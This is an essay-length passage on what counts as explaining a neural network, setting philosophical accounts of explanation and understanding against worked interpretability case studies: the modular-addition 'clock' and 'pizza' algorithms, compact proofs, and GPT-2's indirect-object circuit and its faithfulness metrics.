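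In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez repeats de Regt's example of a student who can correctly answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how carbon dioxide leads to it. That requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

Michael Strevens also thinks that understanding involves grasping an explanation, but he requires the explanation to be correct. Someone who has fully grasped a false theory may feel as enlightened as someone who has grasped a true one, but on his view only the latter understands. De Regt requires only that the theory fit the evidence. The philosopher Catherine Elgin says that an account may only need to be "true enough".

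This matters for neural networks because almost any readable account of one is partly false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, points out that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would be identical to the model.

Some falsehoods harm understanding more than others. Consider two false accounts of the network that adds three digits. On the first, unit A is always zero and the output copies B. Someone who believes this will be wrong about A on nearly every input, but will correctly predict how the output changes if the digits change or if a researcher ablates or steers either unit. On the second account, the network adds the first two digits and then the third. This gives the right activation for A and the right output every time, but it is wrong about what any change to A would do. The first account gives a better understanding of the output, although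 its falsehood is more obvious.

Idealised accounts can give understanding, as long as what they get wrong makes little difference to the behaviour being explained. Physicists, for example, treat planets as points when calculating their orbits. Strevens's requirement seems right for the factors that do make a difference.

### Are networks already explainable?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that people who call neural networks unexplainable confuse explanation with understanding. Their main example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital tried it. To explain why it put a particular image in the "dense" category, we can list every weight, the image's pixel values, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable category. The classification follows from these by deduction,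 which is what Hempel required.

They make the same case for three other models of explanation. The details of the training process and data could explain, statistically, why the network is usually accurate. We could also trace how signals pass from layer to layer, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of causal processes requires, or describe the nodes and layers as a mechanism. In each case, they argue, making an explanation more complex doesn't stop it from being an explanation, just as a deduction from ten million premises can be as valid as one from two. They call this the indefeasibility thesis.

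What complexity does threaten is understanding, and this is where interpretation comes in. For Erasmus and colleagues, to interpret is to take an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and derive a more understandable one from it. One way is to explain less. If a network outputs |x|, the size of a number without its sign, then for positive inputs we can replace |x| with the simpler rule f(x) = x. Another is to approximate. If f is the function that the network computes, we look for a simpler function g that keeps the total squared difference small:

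$$\int_X (f(x)-g(x))^2\,dx.$$

This is a sensible description of what many interpretability methods do, and it shows what they give up. Someone who has learned only the rule f(x) = x will expect an input of −3 to give −3, but the network gives 3. She can correctly say what the network would do with a different input, but only within the range the interpretation covers.

Páez replies that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever causes the output, known or unknown. If "explanation" means a true description that somebody could give, he thinks the claim is false for deep networks. One of his arguments is that we can't verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights would make almost equally accurate predictions. But a researcher with a copy of the network doesn't need to infer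 the weights from its predictions, since she can read them from a file. The argument is stronger for outsiders, who may not have access to a commercial model's weights.

Páez also objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights states particular facts about one artefact. This is a fair point about Hempel, but it's not clear how much it matters, because earlier in the same chapter Páez compares a model to a law of nature on the grounds that it covers infinitely many inputs.

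The hexed salt example seems to me a more serious problem. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a deduction with irrelevant premises is still an explanation, though a worse one, and they say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. But some of it is, because trained models have idle parts like unit A. A deduction from all the weights includes these parts without distinguishing them from the ones that matter, so it is not yet an explanation, though it contains everything needed to find one.

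They considered Woodward's account, which would have helped here, but set it aside partly because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't think such preferences should affect whether something is explainable. That is a reasonable objection to the satisfaction requirement, but whether the hex made the salt dissolve doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Understanding judged by use

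Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and talk about understandable AI. He draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who treat understanding as an ability. In their view, someone understands a thing if she can say what would have happened had it been different, and how to bring about a change she wants. Páez adds other signs of understanding, such as being able to repair a system, profit from it or game it.

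This lets us test understanding by giving people an account of a model and checking whether they get better at predicting the model's behaviour. It also lets the standard vary with the audience, since an engineer fixing a model needs a different account from a doctor deciding whether to act on its output.

Páez recommends *surrogate models*, small, readable models that approximate a large one. In a decision tree, for example, a user can follow a different branch to see what would have changed the result. Like de Regt and Elgin, he doesn't require such an account to be strictly true. He is less keen on isolated statements such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher", from which people can learn how to change an output but not why it changes.

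The evidence he cites only partly supports surrogates. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw only isolated statements of this kind did no better than people who got no explanation. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided a case, but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Lim and colleagues did find that rules taken from decision trees gave people a better understanding than isolated statements did.

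A user can also understand a surrogate without understanding the model it stands in for. One of Páez's examples is short if-then lists that predicted the risk of stroke about as well as some less readable methods trained on the same data. A doctor who masters such a list understands it, and perhaps something about strokes, but she doesn't necessarily understand the other models, because two models can make similar predictions in different ways.

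In the toy network, someone who believes the false story about unit A will still predict the output correctly for all 1,000 possible inputs. If understanding is successful use, and use means predicting outputs from inputs, she understands the network perfectly. She goes wrong only when she tries to change the output by changing unit A.

Páez could reply that changing A is also a use, and that she fails at it. I think that reply is right, but it makes truth a requirement again, because she can succeed at this use only if she is right about what the output depends on inside the network. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do require understanding to be true. Páez thinks they can't consistently require this, because we have no way to verify many claims about what would have happened. That is a real difficulty for historians, who can't rerun the Persian Wars, but researchers can test such claims by rerunning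 a network.

### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the more ambitious view that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. To do this, a network must have picked up regularities in that data. Regularities allow compression. For example, instead of recording where a pendulum is at every moment, we can store an equation and the starting conditions. Training therefore leaves structure in the network, in the form of representations and computations that operate on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*. They admit that it may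 be disappointing, because some networks have memorised their answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

If there is an ur-explanation, an account can be right or wrong about it. An account is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful*, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that it also matches the network step by step, so that the values $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ are close to the network's actual activations $x_i$.

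The condition on activations is too weak by itself, because the false story about unit A gives the correct value of A and the correct output on every input. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the account's causal structure to match the network's at each stage, which rules the story out.

They apply a similar standard to representations, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if a researcher could change the activations so that the network responds to an input without the property as if it had it. Unit A meets only the first condition.

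Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements for its explanations. An explanation must be about the model itself, not the larger product around it, such as the software that picks words from the model's probabilities or lets it use tools. It must also refer to things that really exist in the model, trace causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could be proven false.

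Several accounts may meet these requirements, so in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. *Accuracy* is the probability the explanation assigns to the data used to build it. *Fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to data that were not available when it was built. *Simplicity* can mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers have not yet settled on a measure.

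A further virtue is being *hard to vary*. An explanation E has it if no small change to E would raise the score

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E),$$

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. For example, we could save the label of the "days of the week" neuron in GPT-2 XL by changing it to "days of the week except Thursday, and Philadelphia". Suppose, measuring both terms in bits, that this raises the first term by 8 and the complexity by 20. The score then falls by 12, so the exceptions are not worth adding. If the first term had gone up by 30 instead, the original label would have been too crude.

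Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about *compact proofs*, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. To prove that the toy network always adds correctly, we could run it on all 1,000 inputs. But if we know that the output copies B, we only need to check the weights into and out of B. No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

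The main doubt about their view is whether a network has a single underlying explanation to be faithful to. Williams and colleagues criticise the widespread assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can describe a nerve cell as firing, or describe the opening and closing of ion channels that makes it fire, and neither description is more real than the other. Similarly, sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. There may be no uniquely correct set of features, though researchers often treat this variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the correct one.

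This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the two descriptions of the nerve cell are compatible and each can be right or wrong about the cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can therefore accept several levels of description and say that faithfulness is well defined at each. They already grant that how closely an account should match the network depends on its purpose. It would be worse for them if two incompatible accounts of the same network, at the same level, passed every test equally well. They argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but they also report that two teams gave seemingly valid accounts of one model whose mechanisms contradict each other.

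Even if a network has a unique fundamental explanation, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model depends on it and people couldn't understand it even with help. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, or, in the weaker version, most of it. They offer no argument for this, though they say that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weaker version is true.

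### Judging results by what people can do with them

Some researchers think that worrying about explanation is a distraction. On this pragmatist view, we should judge an interpretability result by whether it helps people achieve a practical goal, such as catching a model's errors or removing dangerous knowledge from it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has favoured this approach since late 2025. Williams and colleagues partly agree. They would judge a breakdown of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it reflects the network's one real structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness.

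Páez also appeals to usefulness, but he cares about what a person can do because she understands the model, whereas a pragmatist can accept a tool that nobody understands, as long as it works.

The case for testing interpretability results by using them is that people can believe a convincing but wrong label for years if no one relies on it. If researchers try to use the label to fix a model and the model doesn't improve, they have learned something. They can also compare the method with simpler ones on the same task. And they can do useful work without first settling what an explanation is.

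A result can be useful without explaining anything. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Similarly, a probe might reliably flag a model's mistakes by reading information that the model never uses. And if an intervention based on an account fails, the account may still be true, because the intervention may have been too crude.

A pragmatist can accept all of this, because she never claimed that useful results were explanations. Her position is a reasonable policy for choosing research projects, but it leaves open whether the results explain anything. It also has a practical drawback, because people who know only that a tool worked in the cases they tried have little idea when it will stop working. An explanation would help them predict this.

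### Four questions to ask of a result

These positions disagree about what to call an explanation, but between them they suggest four questions to ask about any particular result.

1. *Does the account survive intervention?* If researchers change the parts that it mentions, the behaviour should change in the way that the account implies. The parts also have to be ones that the network ordinarily uses.

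2. *Does it exclude rivals?* An account of a network is as weak as Abel's story about the anxious farmers if it could absorb whatever the experiment showed, or if a different account passes the same tests.

3. *Does it predict behaviour that was not used to build it?* People can usually find something in common among the twenty inputs that activate a neuron most. It is harder to say in advance which new inputs will activate it, or where the model will make mistakes.

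4. *Whose concepts does it need?* An account in terms of breast density may mean a lot to a radiologist and little to her patient. The concepts may also come from the researcher and not from the network. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that the model represents features as directions and that only a few are active at once.

The fourth question differs in kind from the others because an account can do poorly on it and still be true. A full list of the weights does as well as possible on the first three questions and needs no concepts beyond arithmetic, but nobody can reason with it.

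## A small network that adds modulo 113

One of the most complete accounts of a trained network is of a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network, studied its weights and activations, and concluded that they had fully worked out its algorithm.

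The network has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 ordinary neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest to test it.

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but still did badly on the test questions. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) says that someone discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for a holiday.

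A network that gets unseen questions right can't be relying on memorised answers alone. This network also doesn't do what a person would do, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large, even though that account gives the right output for all 12,769 questions.

### Adding by rotation

On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because the hand starts again when it passes 12. A clock face with 113 hours would work the same way for sums modulo 113. Each number then has an angle on the face, and we can add two numbers by adding their angles, because a full turn brings the hand back to the same place.

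The network in effect uses several such clocks at once. On the clock with frequency $k$, the hand moves $k/113$ of a full turn for each hour, so the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It works in four steps:

1. The first set of weights, the *embedding*, turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles, for each $k$.
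2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these numbers together and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the total angle. If we write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the two angles, then

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the last set of weights compares the total angle with $\theta_c$, the angle of $c$:

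$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

4. The same weights add up the results for the five frequencies. Since $\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c$ is $w_k(a+b-c)$, this gives

$$\text{score}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If $c$ is the right answer, then $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so the cosine is 1 on all five clocks.

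Take 50 + 80 on the clock with frequency 14. Since 14 × 50 = 700, which is 22 more than a multiple of 113, the hand for 50 is 22/113 of the way round, at 70.1°. The hand for 80 is at 328.1°. The formula in step 2 gives

$$0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) = 0.786,$$

which is the cosine of 38.2°. The hand for 17 is at exactly that angle.

One clock is not enough, because the hand for 25 is only 3.2° away from the hand for 17. But on the clock with frequency 35, the two hands point in almost opposite directions. The table shows what each frequency contributes to the score of four possible answers, if all five have equal weight. (In the trained network the weights differ somewhat.)

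| Answer $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The next-best answers after 17, the correct one, are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.6. The number 18 scores far worse than either, even though it is only one away from 17.

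### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used a *Fourier transform*, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 frequencies the embedding could have contained, only six had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five. The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of their size. The formula in step 4, with one fitted number for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.

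These are observations, and unit A in the three-digit network showed how a perfect correlation can mislead. So Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its *loss*, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
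| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten key patterns in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also made the network's answers significantly worse, while removing any other frequency did not. The formula leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and removing that 5% improved the answers. This is probably the most telling result, because if the 5% contained some other method that the network also uses, removing it should have made the answers worse.

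The story about subtracting 113 gives no reason to expect any of this. For example, it does not explain why removing the wave with frequency 14 harms the network but removing the one with frequency 15 does not.

Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. In all four, removing the key frequencies made the network worse than random guessing, and removing everything else improved it.

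### What happens during grokking

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run to check when the network started to use them. They tracked how well it did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and didn't use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing those frequencies hurt its performance more and more, although with them intact its performance on the training and test questions barely changed. The rotation circuit was forming alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers disappeared from the weights, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, so the sudden jump was the last stage of a gradual change.

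The likely reason is *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The rotation circuit can produce every answer with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so training eventually favours it. Without weight decay or some substitute for it, the networks never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking outside arithmetic, in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic-like tasks.

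Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump in test accuracy would come. Still, they found the circuit by studying a trained network, and used it to make sense of a puzzle about how the network had learned.

### The same task, another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a transformer's design can produce a different algorithm for modular addition. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer like Nanda's, and the other had its attention fixed so that both input numbers always got the same weight. Both learned to add perfectly, and in both the embedding arranged the numbers in circles.

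The standard network used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. The network with fixed attention used one they call the *pizza*. The pizza method treats the two numbers as points on the rim of a circle and finds the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint, as one could tell which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

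For one frequency, the scores under the two methods are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of the two numbers, which is zero when the numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a pizza on one circle gives both pairs the same scores even though their sums are different.

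Since both methods give the right answers, Zhong and colleagues needed tests on which they would differ:

- The pizza averages the two embeddings before doing anything else, so a small change to either one should have the same effect on the scores. The clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one.
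- In a pizza, the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is 0 if the difference accounts for all the variation in that score. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.
- When they kept only one circle from the embedding, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention dropped to zero for inputs that were certain distances apart. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, and the clock formula for only 75%.

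The third test is especially convincing, because the pizza account identifies in advance which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

Some networks may combine the two methods, and many seem to use neither. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with varying amounts of attention. Of those that learned the task, only 34% met the researchers' criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The criterion is strict, so some of the networks that failed it may use a variant of the same idea, but in some the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

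Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the clock formula fitted the full scores of a pizza network better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86%. The network also contained weaker waves at twice each key frequency, which made up for the pizza's weakness with opposite numbers, so the combined output looked like a clock's.

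A close fit between the clock formula and the scores is therefore not enough to show that a network is a clock, but Nanda and colleagues had also looked at the attention heads. In two of the four, the attention given to each number rises and falls as a wave, with the same frequency as the main wave in the information that the head passes on. These heads multiply the two waves together, which a clock requires and a network with fixed attention can't do.

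### Proofs as a measure of explanation

Even in this small network, Nanda and colleagues had described the numbers that enter and leave the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed compact proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. These proofs turn an account of a network into a guarantee of the network's accuracy, and offer a way to measure how much of the network the account leaves unexplained.

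*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copy whatever they attend to. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but someone who knows this mechanism can skip most of them. She can ignore the order of the numbers, for example, because the attention hardly depends on it. The proof has to assume, however, that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

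| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the account | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |

Relying more on the account shortens the proof but weakens the guarantee, because the account is not exactly right. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of similar length across the 151 networks, and found that the guarantee tended to be stronger where the simplified account was closer to the actual weights. Researchers can therefore test how good an explanation is without relying on whether anyone finds it satisfying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this test works regardless of how researchers arrived at the explanation.

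Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the neurons of a pizza network. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. For each frequency, the exact area would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the clock score again, so a layer that can only add numbers up and cut off negative ones can produce it without multiplying the two inputs. (The pizza's extra factor multiplies the whole expression, and is left out here.)

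The rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area. But Yip and colleagues could only use the account to prove an upper limit on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, without running every input. They attributed the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

By this measure, the explanation of even a very small network is incomplete, but the measure may be too harsh. Small errors in different parts of a network often cancel in practice, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they do. A weak guarantee could then mean that a proof is hard to find, even if the explanation has missed nothing important.

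### Explanation without a shared method

The clock account does well on the first of the four questions, about intervention. Removing the components it describes destroys the network's ability to add, while removing the rest does not impair it.

The explanation also excludes its rivals, though this took two teams and several kinds of test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, stress that a network must match a proposed algorithm to be using it, but that a match does not guarantee that it is. Nobody had thought of the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it, so nobody could have tested for it. A supposed clock network may likewise use a third method that nobody has thought of.

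Anyone can run this network on all 12,769 possible inputs, which leaves no new answers to predict. An explanation therefore has to predict something else, such as the behaviour of damaged networks, networks trained from other starting points, or the network at earlier stages of training. Between them, the clock and pizza accounts have made successful predictions about all three.

The account also requires concepts that few people use when they add, such as sines, cosines and frequencies. Nanda and colleagues already knew these from mathematics, and a related case shows why the choice of concepts matters. Researchers who studied networks trained to multiply modulo a prime broke the weights down into the waves used for addition. They found every frequency present, which suggested that multiplication uses a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these were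 the wrong waves for multiplication.

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 81 is $3^4$, 7 is the remainder of $3^8$, and 2 is the remainder of $3^{12}$. To multiply 81 by 7, we can add the exponents 4 and 8 to get 12, so the answer is 2. If we relabel each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition modulo 112. When we write the embedding of a network trained to multiply modulo 113 as a sum of waves over these exponents, it has only a few frequencies, as in the addition network. Relabelling the numbers doesn't change the weights, so a network may look unintelligible only because of the terms someone has chosen to describe it.

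Abel thought that we understand why a neighbour lights a fire by drawing on our own experience of being cold. That approach would have failed here. A researcher who asked herself how she would add 50 and 80 modulo 113 would have concluded that the network subtracts 113 from 130, which is easy to understand but wrong. The network sums cosines at five different frequencies, and nobody adds that way. Yet people can learn the method, work through an example on paper and predict what will happen if part of the network is removed. So an account of a network can be both true and intelligible even if it describes a method we would not use ourselves.

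Beckmann and Queloz go further and count it as a kind of understanding when a model replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit, though they accept that models work differently from people. The explanation doesn't depend on whether they are right to call this understanding.

Winch's point about identifying an action still applies. Nanda and colleagues could recognise that the network was adding because they had set the task and knew what each input and output stood for. Without the concept of addition modulo 113, they would have found a set of waves without knowing what they were for.

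### From small networks to large ones

Researchers don't have this advantage with a chatbot. It is trained to predict text, and they have to guess which tasks its parts carry out. They also cannot list every input. Many circuits share the same weights, so removing everything outside one circuit would usually break others. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task. The accumulating errors that Gross and colleagues struggled with are likely to get worse with every added layer.

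The algorithm may not carry over either. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, but describes the Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition. A language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

Sun and Toneva suggest that if we could show that two models use the same algorithm, even without knowing what it is, we could study the smaller model and apply the result to the larger. Their test makes altered copies of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether each model's internal activations resemble those of the other model's copies about as closely as those of its own. The test distinguished six algorithms they had written by hand for a simple task. On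 one sentence-completion task, language models from the same family tested as alike, although the largest had more than 15 times as many weights as the smallest.

That is encouraging for comparisons within a family of language models. It gives much weaker support for assuming that an account of a purpose-built adder also applies to a chatbot, because in Zhong's experiments holding attention fixed was enough to replace one algorithm with another.

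## A name-completing circuit in GPT-2 and the rival explanations that fit as well

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

The task is called *indirect object identification*. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, or *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

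A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a simple rule. Modular addition also has a simple rule, subtracting 113, but the network that learned modular addition doesn't use it. So Wang and colleagues needed evidence about what GPT-2's components do.

### The heads in order

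GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution with the one it makes in a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for replacements that reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. They then searched in the same way for the heads that feed into those. In the example, the circuit works like this:

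1. At "went", *previous token heads* record that the word before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* look back to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* get the same information by a detour, by finding the "went" that follows the first "John".
3. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") pick up this record and turn the attention of the next heads away from "John".
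4. *Name mover heads* attend to the names, now mostly to "Mary", and copy whichever name they attend to into the output.

The simple rule leaves out two other classes of head. *Negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly because this keeps the model from making high-confidence errors. *Backup name mover heads* take over when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

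They checked several of these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Another test concerned what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. Patching in their outputs from sentences that implied a different position for the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8% as much. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and hardly at all which name it was. The crossing-out rule alone gives no reason to expect this.

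### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole by ablating all the heads outside it. They replaced each activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, rather than with zero, because later parts of the model may depend on the activation's usual level. This removes information about which name occurs twice, but keeps the information that a name should come next.

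They scored the circuit in three ways:

- *Faithfulness* compares the circuit's output with the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. (This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, since it compares only outputs.)
- *Completeness* asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that would do worst, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.
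- *Minimality* asks whether every head is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and its output was only 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they published. But the smaller circuit did poorly on completeness, because the full model performed much better than it did when both lost the same random heads.

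The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each passage, such as one saying Mary had a good day, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

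The account covers only attention heads, but the model can't do the task at all if every layer of ordinary neurons except the first is removed. Wang and colleagues left the role of those layers for later work.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on several choices that other researchers might have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices while keeping the circuit the same.

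Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were much higher. The closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed also specifies the positions in the sentence, and the typical score for that version was well over 100%. This means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating at every position in the sentence.

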